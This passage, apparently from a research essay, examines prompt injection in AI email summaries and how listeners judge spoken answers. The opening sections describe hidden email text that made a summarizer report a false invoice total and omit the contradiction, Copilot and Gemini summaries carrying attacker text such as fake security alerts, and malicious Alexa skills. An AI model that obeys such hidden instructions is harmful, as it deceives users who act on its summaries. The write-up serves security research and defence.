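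Gibney prepared two versions of a business email that looked almost identical to the recipient. Only one contained hidden text, which contradicted the visible message and told the model to leave the contradiction out. Gibney wrote down four details to look for in the summaries before having the model summarize each email ten times.

| Detail in the summary | Clean email | Tampered email |
|---|---|---|
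| False invoice total of €46,200 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| False date and time | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Person named in the visible email | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Deadline in the visible email | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The false total was more than five times the real one. None of the tampered summaries mentioned a conflict or any sign of the added text. The false details completely replaced the real ones, so the summaries contained no inconsistency for a reader to notice. If a voice assistant had read one aloud, the listener would have heard a normal account of an invoice.

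Choosing the four details in advance matters because language models vary their wording. A tester who looks through the results first can always find some difference between two sets of summaries. The comparison with the clean email also makes it possible to estimate Δ, the measure of a passage's influence introduced earlier. For the false total, the estimate is

Δ = 10/10 − 0/10 = 1

This is the largest possible value, and it shows that the added text caused the false total in this setup. Gibney designed the text to produce that total, so the effect was intentional, which Δ alone cannot show.

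The result is much weaker evidence about other emails. Gibney set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness in its choice of words, to zero, so the ten runs were close to repeats of a single trial. They show that the result was stable for this email and this model. If the trials had been independent, ten successes would have indicated a true success rate above roughly 74%, with 95% confidence. Estimating the rate for emails in general would require testing many different emails.

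Gibney acknowledges that the test used one message and one model, and that the summarizer had no safeguards by design, which Gibney calls "the most vulnerable way a system like this could be built". Gibney expects other models to behave similarly in an equally unprotected system, but did not test any. Chang and colleagues found a much lower success rate in a different kind of task, so results can vary a great deal with the model and the attack.

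The test also combined hiding the added text from the recipient with putting an instruction in it. Gibney did not test either alone, so it is unclear whether the same instruction would have worked as well in plain view. Since concealment makes no difference to someone who hears only the summary, a test with all the text visible would be more useful for judging voice assistants.

ReversingLabs, another security company, brought Forcepoint's findings to a wider audience, reporting that they show attackers can silently tamper with information employees use to make decisions. The laboratory test involved no employees or decisions, so it shows only that attackers can silently tamper with information from one unprotected summarizer. Separately, Forcepoint says its researchers have found injected instructions in real attacks.

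Commercial products usually have safeguards, which can differ within a single product. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* reported in March 2026 on three ways to have Microsoft Copilot summarize an email. The user could press the Summarize button in Outlook, ask Copilot in an Outlook side panel, or ask Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program.

When the injected text was obvious, Outlook's Summarize button detected it and refused to summarize the email. When the email was longer and more natural, the button sometimes gave a normal summary and sometimes included fragments of the attacker's text. The side panel was usually more cautious, but in some email programs it also followed the injected instructions. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to write a normal summary and add the attacker's content at the end. In one demonstration, the added text looked like a security warning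 from Microsoft.

A user would probably think of all three as the same Copilot, but the differences suggest that a safe result in one is weak evidence that another is safe. This matters for voice because a company could test its email summaries thoroughly on screen and then offer them through a car or headset, where a different program might fetch the email, prompt the model or check the answer. Permiso did not test a voice interface, so it is unknown whether Copilot's spoken answers would have done better or worse.

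Permiso gives no counts, only descriptions such as "in some cases" and "more likely", so the ordering of the three could change with more trials. But Microsoft reproduced the behavior within five days of Permiso's January 23 report and finished releasing its fixes on March 11, which supports the basic finding better than press coverage would.

*AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, 2026) reported that the findings did not indicate widespread use by attackers. Andi Ahmeti, the Permiso researcher who found the flaw, told Underhill that people's skepticism about suspicious emails "does not transfer to AI-generated summaries". This is plausible because the warning appears in a panel that the user associates with Microsoft, but Permiso did not measure whether skepticism transfers.

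The official record describes the Copilot flaw differently from most of the coverage. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) describes an attacker obtaining information, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA marks exploitation as "none". Permiso had found that Copilot could put details from a user's recent Teams messages in a link. If the user clicked it, those details could reach the attacker.

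Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists a severity score of 7.1 out of 10. The standard scoring formula rates the loss of confidential information, marked high here, separately from damage to the integrity of information, marked low. With no loss of confidentiality, the score would be 4.3. A flaw that only made summaries false could therefore look minor in a company's list of repairs, much as disinformation ranked last among the Gemini threats. Both scoring systems come from fields that worry mainly about what an attacker can take or control, and neither has an obvious way to count harm to a person who acts on a false answer.

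Google's email summaries had shown a similar weakness in July 2025. IT Brew's *In summary* reports that a researcher working through 0din, a program that pays for reports of AI flaws, made Gemini add a false security alert and a phone number to an email summary. Google said it was continually strengthening its defenses and had seen no active attacks of this kind.

Kev Breen of the security company Immersive tried the technique several days after 0din published it. The false alert still appeared in Gemini's summary, but the summary began with a note that the email included a hidden warning in the signature. A simple count of successful attacks would miss this clue that something was wrong, although the clue could affect whether a user calls the number. If the summary were read aloud, a listener who interrupted it would probably already have heard the clue, because it came first.

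### Impostor apps on Alexa and Google speakers

Long before voice assistants used large language models, they had trouble showing users who was speaking. Amazon lets outside developers add voice apps, called skills, to Alexa, and Google had a similar system called Actions, so a user who asks for a quiz or a bank balance may be talking to another company's software through the same speaker. *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?* (2019) points out that the colored light on an Amazon Echo shows the state of the device but not which skill is running. A user may not know whether an answer comes from Amazon or from someone else.

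In *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018) studied Alexa's speech recognition with 11,460 speech samples and found that it consistently misheard some words in the same way. An attacker could exploit these errors to make Alexa open a malicious skill instead of the one the user asked for. Kumar and colleagues also showed that the attack could target particular demographic groups, so some users may face more risk than others.

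*Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills* (2018), by another team, covers skills on both Alexa and Google Assistant. It describes "voice masquerading", in which a running skill poses as another skill or as the assistant itself. A malicious skill could pretend to have closed while it went on listening, or pretend to hand the conversation to a trusted service and then ask for private information. The review *Smart Home Personal Assistants* (2019) adds that the same team sampled five vulnerable skills and diverted requests from more than half of them.

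In 2019 the German company Security Research Labs (SRLabs) tested whether Amazon and Google would catch such apps before they reached the public. Tom's Guide's *Amazon, Google Fail to Spot Voice Apps That Spy on Users* reports that SRLabs submitted eight apps, four for each assistant, posing as simple services such as horoscopes, and that Amazon and Google approved all eight. According to SRLabs' *Smart Spies* (2019), apps of this kind could listen in on users or ask them for their passwords.

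According to the trade site Voicebot's report, *SR Labs Demonstrates Phishing and Eavesdropping Attacks on Amazon Echo* (2019), SRLabs told Amazon and Google about the attacks around July 2019, and the apps were removed. Google also began a review of its Actions, which led to a widespread outage. In December, six weeks after disclosing the attacks publicly, SRLabs tested again and found them still possible, so the first fixes were insufficient, as they were with Gemini.

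Amazon and Google review skills before publication, but a skill runs on its developer's server, so the developer can change what it does after approval. *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, a study of 90,194 Alexa skills, found that developers could still do this and could publish a skill under any company's name. The firm's name in the Larkfield message is similarly unverified.

The developer of an impostor skill had to write software, get it through review and wait for someone to open it, whereas the attacker in SafeBreach's tests only had to send a notification. The older problem was also easier to solve in one respect, because Amazon's software could always identify which skill was running and could have announced it or given each skill a distinct sound. When a language model combines several notifications into one answer, the software can identify which notifications went in, but it may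 not be able to trace a particular sentence to the notification it came from.

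## Experiments on whether listeners notice wrong answers

Security tests show that an attacker can change what an assistant says aloud, but the attacker gains nothing unless the listener believes it. SafeBreach did not test whether listeners would. Other researchers have studied related questions, such as whether people can tell a right spoken answer from a wrong one, and whether they find a claim more credible when they hear it. Most of the wrong answers in their experiments were a model's own mistakes or errors that the researchers planted in general-knowledge texts.

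### Accepting or rejecting a spoken answer

González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) compared spoken and on-screen answers in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*. They had a question-answering system use Wikipedia to answer questions that people had typed into Google. They recruited seven groups of 75 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person had to accept or reject the system's answers to 40 questions.

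The researchers chose questions so that half the answers were wrong. Accepting a right answer earned 15 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 15 cents, and rejecting an answer had no effect on pay. Someone who accepted everything would have made the correct decision half the time.

Five groups heard a synthetic voice. One heard only the answer, and another also heard the system's confidence as a percentage. The other three heard the answer, the confidence, the title of a Wikipedia article and evidence from it, which was a single sentence, a longer passage, or a one-sentence summary written by a person. Two more groups read the sentence or the passage on a screen.

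| What came with the answer | Correct decisions when heard | Correct decisions when read |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.2% | Not tested |
| Confidence | 68.1% | Not tested |
| Confidence and a human-written summary | 71.3% | Not tested |
| Confidence and one evidence sentence | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Confidence and a long passage | 70.4% | 77.6% |

People who heard only the answer did little better than chance. This format is closest to an assistant that replies "Thursday" when asked about a parcel. Yet about half of them said the responses had helped them decide, so people may not realize how little information they have.

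People did significantly worse when they heard the long passage than when they read it, and no better than when they heard only the confidence figure. But when the evidence was a single sentence, listeners did as well as readers. The long passage took 30 to 40 seconds to play, and the sentence took about 15. Nearly 65% of listeners found the passage too long, while more than 85% of readers thought the same text was the right length.

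Older research fits this pattern. *Voicing Uncertainty* (2024) cites a finding that people remember more of a short paragraph when they hear it but more of a long one when they read it. *Hear Me Out* (2023) describes a laboratory study from more than 20 years ago in which people judged the relevance of search results faster and more accurately on a screen than when someone read the results to them.

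Wrong answers matter most for security because an attacker would supply them. Listeners accepted about 40 out of 100 wrong answers when they heard only the answer and the confidence figure, and about 34 when they also heard an evidence sentence. Readers with the long passage on screen accepted about 30.

These figures also make it possible to work out how people treated right answers. If people accept *R* out of 100 right answers and *W* out of 100 wrong ones, then

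accuracy = (R + 100 − W) / 2

For listeners with only the confidence figure, an accuracy of 68.1 and a *W* of 40 give an *R* of about 76. For listeners with the evidence sentence, *R* is about 85. The evidence sentence therefore led people to accept about nine more of every hundred right answers, but only six fewer of every hundred wrong ones.

The human-written summary is the condition most like a spoken summary, and its 3.2-point advantage over confidence alone was not statistically significant. The summary was as short as the evidence sentence but also included information from the rest of the passage. González and colleagues suggest that listeners had to take in too much in too little time. Participants described the summary as long more often than they did the sentence, which supports this explanation. The experiment did not measure memory load, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

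This is discouraging for spoken summaries, because a person wrote the ones in this experiment, and a model's could also contain mistakes. The evidence sentence, by contrast, was short and read verbatim from Wikipedia. The experiment doesn't exactly match how voice assistants are used, because its summary supported a separate answer, whereas an assistant's summary of a message usually is the answer.

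Most of the errors that people missed were plausible. In one example, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua as the patron saint of adoptive parents, with 37% confidence. The evidence said only that he was a Portuguese priest and friar. Given the payment rules, accepting an answer with a 37% chance of being right loses about four cents on average:

0.37 × 15 − 0.63 × 15 = −3.9

Many people accepted it anyway. Plausible but irrelevant evidence of this kind accounted for 60 to 65% of the errors. In another 30 to 35%, the evidence shared words with the question but supported a different answer. Neither kind sounds odd, so a listener has to follow the content closely to notice the error.

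The experiment could overstate or understate how often listeners notice wrong answers in everyday use. Participants knew that wrong answers were possible, lost money by accepting them and had nothing else to do, so they were probably more alert than a driver would be. But they hadn't chosen the questions and couldn't look anything up, whereas someone with a personal interest in the answer might check it.

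### Hearing a claim instead of reading it

González and colleagues did not test the bare answer on screen, so their results don't show whether hearing the answer makes it more convincing. Gaiser and Utz, in *Is Hearing Really Believing?* (2024), came closer in two online experiments with 399 and 398 people in Germany. Some participants read answers laid out like search results, and others heard recordings of the same words in Alexa's voice. The topics included the number of bones in the body and what to do if you meet a wolf. Half the answers contained false information, such as advice to feed the wolf.

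Participants rated each answer's credibility from 1 to 7. Listeners gave an average rating of 5.66 and readers 5.44 in the first experiment, and 5.75 and 5.54 in the second. Both differences were small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen listener would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if hearing the answer made no difference.

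False information also lowered credibility ratings less when people heard it than when they read it. In the researchers' statistical model, errors lowered the rating by 0.57 points for readers and 0.36 for listeners in the first experiment, and by 0.50 and 0.31 in the second. Even readers were not good at catching errors, though. They gave the false answers an average rating of about 5.2 out of 7, compared with about 5.5 from listeners.

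Gaiser and Utz also varied whether answers came with a reputable source, a weaker one such as a lifestyle magazine, or none. In both experiments, listeners found answers without a source about as credible as those with a reputable one. Readers found answers without a source less credible in the first experiment but not in the second, so it is unclear whether listeners and readers really differ.

The result for listeners alone suggests that an assistant can leave out the source without making its answer less convincing. But naming a weak source lowered listeners' ratings, so people use this information when they get it. Telling someone that a text came from an unsaved number might therefore help, although these experiments tested websites rather than senders.

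### Speech or conversation?

An answer's format may matter as much as its sound. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants got the same information from an encyclopedia page, a chatbot typing its answer or a video of a voice assistant answering aloud. For half the topics, the information contained factual errors or contradicted itself, such as advice that people make loud noises near a wolf so that it won't notice them.

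In both experiments, people who heard the voice assistant were worse at telling accurate from inaccurate answers than people who read the encyclopedia. In the first experiment, listeners also did worse than people who watched the chatbot type. In the second, they did not do significantly worse than people who watched the chatbot, who also did worse than the encyclopedia's readers.

The comparison with the chatbot is more relevant to spoken summaries, because a phone's written summary also comes from an assistant. One experiment found that listeners did worse than chatbot users, while the other found no such disadvantage. A company that moved its summaries from speech to a typed chat might therefore gain less than the encyclopedia results suggest.

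Participants rated online encyclopedias as more trustworthy overall than voice assistants or chatbots, yet they gave higher ratings to the specific answers they heard from the voice assistant. Removing the names Alexa, ChatGPT and Wikipedia in the second experiment made no significant difference. Anderl and colleagues also found that listeners considered the information harder to understand, so ease of understanding does not explain why the voice was more convincing.

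Utz, who worked on both sets of experiments, offers two explanations. People treat a spoken answer like a remark in conversation, where they normally assume the other person is telling the truth. They also can't reread speech to look for contradictions. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) provides some support for the first explanation. Among 2,165 Americans, those who received speech with text saw the system as more human-like than those who received text alone.

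*Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens* (2021) reports that Alexa users in its study accepted most of what Alexa told them, including some factual errors. In an extreme case, one participant asked several times who held the Seattle Mariners' home run record. When Alexa failed to answer, she concluded that the information did not exist.

*See what I'm saying?* (2020) compared how 16 native and 16 non-native English speakers used Google Assistant. Twelve of the native speakers preferred the smart speaker, while ten of the non-native speakers preferred the phone, partly because they could check the screen for what they had missed by ear. These preferences suggest that non-native speakers may find a false spoken answer harder to check, though they are not measures of accuracy.

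Several studies found that speech was no more credible than text, or was less credible. *Voicing Uncertainty* cites an experiment in which people rated a text-only news site as more credible than an audio-only one. Gaiser and Utz cite a 2021 study of messaging apps by S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues, which found no significant difference in credibility between audio and text. That null result deserves particular weight here because the study involved messages rather than encyclopedia facts.

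*Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023) found no substantial differences in credibility when 606 people read texts in a ChatGPT-style window, on a Wikipedia-style page or as plain text. The texts were not read aloud and contained no mistakes, so the study provides little evidence about how well people catch errors. It does suggest that a chatbot's appearance alone doesn't make accurate text more believable.

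Speech may also influence what people choose. ScienceBlog reports a series of studies by Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav in which spoken recommendations for products such as brownies, blenders and beer had more influence than the same recommendations in writing. Some of the recordings imitated a smart speaker. Choosing a beer carries little risk, so the effect may not extend to a request for money or documents.

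Hearing an answer probably makes it more convincing in some settings, but the effect is small and inconsistent. IWM's *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), an announcement from the German research institute where Gaiser wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject, reports more broadly that smart speaker users rarely question the answers they receive and that people rate identical information as more credible when they hear it. Gaiser's experiments support the second claim, but not every study does.

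### News with a different slant

An attacker can slant the news without stating anything false. In *Meet Malexa, Alexa's Malicious Twin* (2020), Sharevski, Babin and colleagues built an Alexa skill that covertly reworded news about workplace safety. The skill changed a few words in each headline to make the government's penalties against companies sound lighter, but kept the companies, accidents and dollar amounts the same.

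The researchers brought 220 people into a laboratory in Chicago and told them they were testing a new skill for news briefings. Each person asked Alexa for the news and heard three headlines. A random half heard the original wording and the rest the altered wording. Everyone then answered questions about how the government had responded to the accidents. Afterwards the researchers explained the real purpose and let participants withdraw their answers.

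The rewording had a large effect. Among women, more than 80% of those who heard the original headlines considered the government's response adequate, compared with 26% of those who heard the altered ones. Among men, the figures were 77% and 34%. People who heard the altered version were also more likely to think the response had benefited the companies and less likely to think it had benefited the workers. The rating scale's printed labels contradict the paper's discussion of the results, but the discussion and the percentages agree on the direction of the effect.

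How often people used voice assistants made no significant difference to their opinions within either group. Experience therefore didn't seem to protect them, although only about a fifth of the sample used an assistant most of the time.

The study is weaker evidence about whether listeners notice an attack than its size suggests. Participants heard only one version, so they had nothing to compare the headlines with. Someone who hears that a company got off lightly and concludes that the penalty was light has understood the headline correctly. The study measured opinions immediately afterwards and did not test whether anyone became suspicious.

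The study also had no group that read the headlines on a screen, and the same rewording might have worked just as well in print. The original headlines used strong language, such as one company facing "major retribution", so part of the difference may come from how severe they made the penalties sound. Two-thirds of the participants were between 18 and 22, and the sample leaned liberal. Sharevski and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and warn that other kinds of news might produce different ones.

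Even so, the experiment shows that security tests can miss misleading summaries. Gibney's method checks email summaries for four chosen details, so it would not flag one that keeps every name and number but makes an urgent warning sound routine.

### How often readers check sources

Recent studies of chatbots suggest that many people rarely open the sources shown on their screens. If so, listeners may lose less by not having links than one might expect.

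*Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) asked 394 Americans to research a controversial topic with a chatbot and write a short essay. Four groups each saw the chatbot's sources in a different layout, and a fifth group saw no sources. Participants clicked on sources an average of 0.32 to 0.85 times per session, depending on the layout. They hovered over sources much more often, about 24 to 27 times when the details were always visible and four or five times when they were not. Some of this hovering may have been accidental, but a visible source card shows the title, website and a short extract without a click.

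People still read few of the cited sources when they had a stronger reason to look. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, showed 372 participants a video on how to check sources, then required them to cite at least four. The chatbot displayed about 26 citations per person. Participants opened sources to read them 1.2 to 4.5 times on average, depending on the layout. Even if they opened a different source each time, they read only about 5 to 17% of the citations. Their total reading time averaged 23 to 69 seconds, in a study that took a median of 23 minutes.

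Written answers often have no link to open either. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analyzed 489,283 exchanges from real chatbot conversations. Among the 368,644 in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9% of the chatbot's answers used language that suggested outside support, such as a mention of research or experts, but only 1.33% included a web address. The gap remains wide after correcting for errors in the software that detected such language. A reader who sees "according to experts" with no link is in much the same position as a listener.

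Users questioned the chatbots more often than the click counts might suggest. In 28.7% of those exchanges, the user's next message asked for support for the answer or disputed it. The records don't show whether users also clicked on links or searched elsewhere. Listeners can question a spoken answer just as easily as readers can question a written one.

A simple calculation shows how far the argument from unused links goes. Let *q* be the share of readers who open the source, *a* the share of people who believe a false answer without opening it, and *b* the share who still believe it afterwards. If listeners have no source but otherwise behave like readers, then

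loss from speech = a − [(1 − q)a + qb] = q(a − b)

Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of people believe a false answer without checking it and 20% believe it after checking. If one reader in ten opens the source and no listeners do, 56% of readers believe the answer, compared with 60% of listeners, a difference of four percentage points. If half the readers open it, the difference rises to 20 points.

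The studies of essay writing suggest a low *q*, but people may check more when they have something to lose. Someone paid a few dollars to write 50 words about health care has little reason to read a source closely, but might open a message before acting on its request for a $5,000 transfer. None of these studies measured checking in that situation.

Sources can also help the people who do use them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that providing sources made people less likely to rely on a chatbot's wrong answers and more likely to rely on its right ones. Explanations written by the chatbot increased reliance on both, though people were more cautious when an explanation contradicted itself. If this also holds for speech, an assistant that explains its answer in its own words could make a false answer more convincing.

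Readers also benefit from information they don't have to click to see. In the experiment by González and colleagues, nobody could follow a link, yet people made better decisions when they read the long passage on a screen than when they heard it. A messaging app also shows the sender's label without a click. The low click rates are therefore a good reason not to worry much about missing web links in spoken answers, but they don't justify dismissing the loss of a sender's label or the original message, which readers can see at a glance.

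### From wrong answers to targeted attacks

None of these experiments tested listeners with an altered message that appeared to come from someone they knew. González and colleagues used a model's naturally occurring errors, and Anderl and colleagues used errors in general knowledge. Sharevski and colleagues came closest to testing an attack, but they changed the slant of public news and did not ask anyone to act on it. Studies of how blind people handle deceptive email and how well listeners detect cloned voices address other parts of the problem.

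A targeted message could be harder to catch than a wrong fact. Most of the errors that González and colleagues analyzed got past people because they sounded plausible, and an attacker can choose a plausible request. In SafeBreach's demonstration, the user's manager appeared to ask for research documents. This is an ordinary request, and a listener may have no general knowledge that contradicts it.

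But people know more about their contacts than about patron saints. A listener might find it strange that a manager had used WhatsApp, or had asked for a document they discussed that morning. An unusual request could also prompt a phone call, which a trivia question never would. These experiments therefore don't show how often listeners would act on a false message, and a credibility rating of 5.5 out of 7 for bad advice about wolves doesn't mean that most people would follow it.

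## Studies of people who rely on screen readers

Blind and low-vision people were judging strangers' messages by ear long before voice assistants began to summarize them. Many depend on a screen reader to read their email, including fraudulent messages. By May 2011, five months before Apple built Siri into the iPhone, researchers had published interviews with blind people about how they spotted fraud. This research fills part of a gap in the listening experiments because it uses messages written to deceive the recipient.

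Screen readers are only partly comparable to spoken summaries, because a screen reader reads text verbatim and its user controls what it reads. They can skip ahead, slow it down, repeat a line or have a word spelled out. Someone listening to a summary can ask for it again but hears only the model's wording. If the model leaves out a clue that a screen reader would have read aloud, the listener has no chance to notice it.

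Going back over a message character by character takes time, though. If a screen reader spells out three characters a second, the Larkfield message, at about 270 characters, takes a minute and a half, more than four times as long as an ordinary reading. Someone with dozens of emails to read is unlikely to do this unless they already suspect something.

Most of the studies concern phishing, in which a message or website poses as a trusted person or organization to get money, passwords or other information. The studies are small, and none had as many as 55 blind or low-vision people in a group. *SoK* (Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 45 phishing studies and classed email experiments with fewer than 55 people per group as small.

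### Warnings in the part people skip

*Design and Evaluation of Inclusive Email Security Indicators* (Yu, Ashok and colleagues, 2023) reports a three-step study with 41 blind and low-vision people. In the first step, 21 people acted as a manager's assistant and sorted three emails in Gmail, two of them phishing. Twelve asked to switch to Gmail's basic view, which is easier to navigate with a screen reader but did not show the warnings on the phishing emails. Of the nine who stayed with the standard view, only two noticed a warning, one of them only after the interviewer asked whether the emails were legitimate.

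Five of the 21 then helped design a new warning. It played a bell and a short spoken alert when the user opened a suspicious email. Pressing a key brought up the full warning over the whole page.

In the third step, 20 new participants went through five emails under both designs. Three emails were phishing and two were legitimate, but the researchers put a false warning on one of the legitimate ones, so there were four warnings to notice. Yu and colleagues compared the designs using only each person's first round, because participants had already heard the emails by the second.

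None of the nine people who started with Gmail's design noticed all four warnings, while nine of the eleven who started with the new design did. The other two heard the alert but didn't press the key, which the researchers had not yet started explaining to participants. Both groups knew that some emails might carry a warning, so Gmail's poor result wasn't due to people having no reason to expect one.

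The main problem was where Gmail put its warnings. An email's header contains the sender, the date, and buttons for replying, printing and adding labels. A sighted person can scan these at a glance, but a screen reader announces them one at a time, so people skip them. Some participants jumped straight to the body of the email. Others moved from link to link and missed any warning that wasn't a link. One listened to a whole email from the inbox list and then didn't read the opened page, where the warning was.

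The position of a warning mattered in Gmail's standard view. Of the eight people who used it, seven missed a warning icon in the header of one email, and six missed the same kind of icon in another. Nobody missed either of the two warnings at the start of an email's body, although those were also longer and easier to reach with keyboard shortcuts.

Noticing a warning did not reliably lead people to the right decision. Yu and colleagues found no significant difference between the designs in how well people identified phishing, though with 20 participants they could easily have missed one. Five of the 20 accepted a phishing email as legitimate after noticing its warning. Some thought Gmail's warning sounded tentative because it stated only that the message "may not have been sent by" the named sender. The new design also led three of eleven people to reject the legitimate email with the mistaken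 warning, while nobody in the Gmail group rejected it.

One figure in favor of the new design is doubtful. Yu and colleagues report that, among people who used Gmail's design first, the share who caught all three phishing emails rose from 44% to 64% when they switched. But that group had nine people, and no whole number out of nine comes to 64%. Seven out of eleven does, so the 64% may belong to the other group.

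### Trusting the sender's name

People also often ignored the sender after opening an email. *A big phish is (not) in sight* (Janeiro, 2024), a master's thesis from the University of Lisbon, combined ten interviews, 59 forum posts and lab sessions with 14 people. In the inbox list, participants used the sender to discard emails from unknown or unlikely sources. Once they opened an email, they often went straight to the content, and if it sounded legitimate, they accepted the email without looking further.

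Khan, Atique and Javed (2024) ran a phishing study in Pakistan, *Investigating Phishing Threats in the Email Browsing Experience of Visually Impaired Individuals*. They asked 11 people to play the head of a regional electricity company's Lahore division and work through a backlog of six ordinary emails and four phishing emails. Participants believed the study was about accessibility. The researchers left one person out of the analysis for using screen magnification as well as a screen reader.

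One of the phishing emails appeared to come from the division head's boss and asked for an invoice to be paid quickly and discreetly. All ten participants agreed to pay it. They relied on the sender's name, and none checked the address, which contained a string of random characters. "I can't make the boss angry," one explained. Across all the emails, only four of the ten ever had their screen reader read out a sender's address.

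This is the closest any of these studies comes to SafeBreach's demonstration, in which Gemini announced a false request from the user's manager. It is strong evidence that a familiar name can override other clues in this inbox, but weak evidence of how often that happens. None of the ten participants caught the email, but if each had the same independent chance of catching it, the 95% upper confidence bound on the detection rate would be about 26%.

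The role-play probably made the email harder to catch. The participants had never met the boss, so they couldn't compare the request with how he usually wrote or what he usually asked for. An employee whose real manager asked for a secret payment might well call to check. The participants also had no money at stake. Zhuo and colleagues point out that people in a study may be less careful than usual because nothing depends on their decisions, or more careful because they know someone is watching.

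Participants did better with a fake alert about unusual account activity, which seven of ten caught. One said they had received similar scams before. Eight people caught at least one of the four phishing emails, but only one caught three, and nobody caught them all. Even so, nine of the ten described themselves as very cautious about phishing.

The studies by Khan and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and Janeiro had no sighted group. They can show how screen reader users miss a clue, but not whether these users miss more clues than sighted people, who also fall for emails from a supposed boss.

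### Errors that people can hear

By contrast, none of the eight blind people in the 2011 interviews for *F for Fake* fell for any of the ten phishing emails they read. Blythe, Petrie and Clark had asked them to point out anything suspicious. The researchers had expected blind people to be more vulnerable to phishing because they might miss visual warnings.

The screen reader itself helped participants spot deception. One said, "I've never thought of my screen reader as a security device before". A misspelling that a sighted person might skim over sounded garbled when read aloud, even at high speed. Replacing a letter with a similar-looking number can fool a sighted reader, but it sounds different aloud. A copied bank logo did little to persuade participants because the screen reader announced it only as an image.

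Sharevski and Zeidieh (2024), in *Assessing Suspicious Emails with Banner Warnings Among Blind and Low-Vision Users*, found similar habits in a more realistic setting. The 21 participants went through their own spam folders on their own devices, using their usual screen reader or magnifier. The researchers triggered a harmless sign-up email that Gmail tends to mark as phishing, so that most participants would come across a phishing warning.

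Participants' main clues included mistakes they could hear, such as misspellings, strange addresses and symbols where letters should be. They also noticed when a message didn't fit their lives. One pointed out that a blind person who can't drive can tell that an offer of car insurance is fake. Another became suspicious when the screen reader found nothing to read, because the sender had put the whole message in an image.

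But many of the same people missed or ignored the warnings, and the researchers had to direct them back. Several had set their screen readers much faster than normal speech, which made it hard to tell whether the warning was part of the email. Six of the 21 said they had fallen for phishing or spam. Sharevski and Zeidieh do not give a detection rate, which would mean little because everyone had different emails and knew the emails were in the spam folder.

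The Pakistani participants noticed far fewer errors. One phishing email misspelled the name of the national tax authority in a way that sounded right when spoken, and nobody caught it. Only two people caught a grammatical mistake in the fake account alert, and only one noticed its texting abbreviations. That person had been reading letter by letter, which they said would take too long for everyday email.

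These results are compatible because the studies involved different kinds of error. Reading aloud exposes a misspelling only if it changes how the word sounds. Khan and colleagues chose some of their errors with this in mind, whereas Blythe and colleagues took their emails from an archive of real scams, written mostly for sighted people.

Blythe and colleagues also told people to look for anything suspicious, while Khan and colleagues gave them a lot of work to do. The eight interviewees also belonged to an association of blind computer users and knew a great deal about computers. Their interviews show what an expert can hear when listening for fraud, which is a poor guide to what most people will notice while doing something else.

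Blythe and colleagues' own survey supports this more cautious reading. Of 224 people who sorted phishing from genuine emails online, 32 were blind or partially sighted. The researchers predicted that this group would do better, but found no significant difference in accuracy or in how logos affected people's judgments. With groups of 32 and 192, the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, so it could have missed a smaller one in either direction.

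Website names that sound alike cause trouble even when people know that some of the sites are fake. In *GuardLens*, Kaushik, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) tested a browser tool that collects security information about a website in one place, including how long ago its name was registered. Nineteen screen reader users each visited two copies of well-known sites, one with the tool and one without. The copies' names sounded the same as the originals but were spelled differently.

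Without the tool, 45% recognized the copy as suspect. Those who did often had the address spelled out, either from habit or because it sounded odd. Those who didn't tended to rely on familiarity, and one was "extremely sure" because they had been on the website before. With the tool, 72% recognized the copy. The tool helped partly by prompting people to check the spelling, so being able to go back was useful once they had a reason to do it.

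The tool also made people more suspicious of legitimate but little-known sites, and it could not overcome a strong expectation. One participant heard that a copy of Amazon's site was only 11 months old, decided this must refer to a renewed security certificate, and trusted the site.

### After a model rewrites the message

None of these studies tested summaries written by a language model, but their findings suggest that a summary could remove clues that some listeners depend on to recognize phishing. A model normally writes correct, fluent sentences even when the original is badly written, so its summary of a phishing email with five misspellings will probably contain none. Sharevski and Zeidieh cite earlier research in which blind people found well-written text more credible even when the page's appearance would have made a sighted person suspicious.

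A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If a message contains several independent clues, and a listener notices clue *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the chance of noticing at least one is

P(notice) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

Suppose a message has three audible misspellings, each with a 30% chance of catching the listener's attention, and an unlikely request with a 20% chance. Someone who hears the message verbatim has about a 73% chance of noticing something:

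1 − 0.7³ × 0.8 ≈ 0.73

If the summary corrects the spelling but keeps the request, the chance falls to 20%. These probabilities are invented. Real clues are also not independent, because someone who hears one mistake will listen harder for the next, so removing the first few clues would be even more harmful.

The loss is smaller for messages that had no errors. Blythe and colleagues examined 100 phishing messages from October 2009 and found that 38 had no obvious spelling or grammar mistakes, and only 11 had three or more spelling errors. Even then, listening carefully for mistakes would have missed many scams.

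The table compares what happens to different clues. The last column is an inference from how summaries work, because no participants in these studies heard a summary.

| Clue | Through a screen reader | In a model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling that changes the sound | Often audible | Probably corrected |
| Misspelling that sounds right | Inaudible unless the user has it spelled out | Probably corrected |
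| Strange sender address | Audible if the user goes to it | Usually absent |
| Email provider's warning | Audible if the user doesn't skip it | Present only if the assistant receives it and passes it on |
| Unlikely request | Audible | Usually present, perhaps in milder words |
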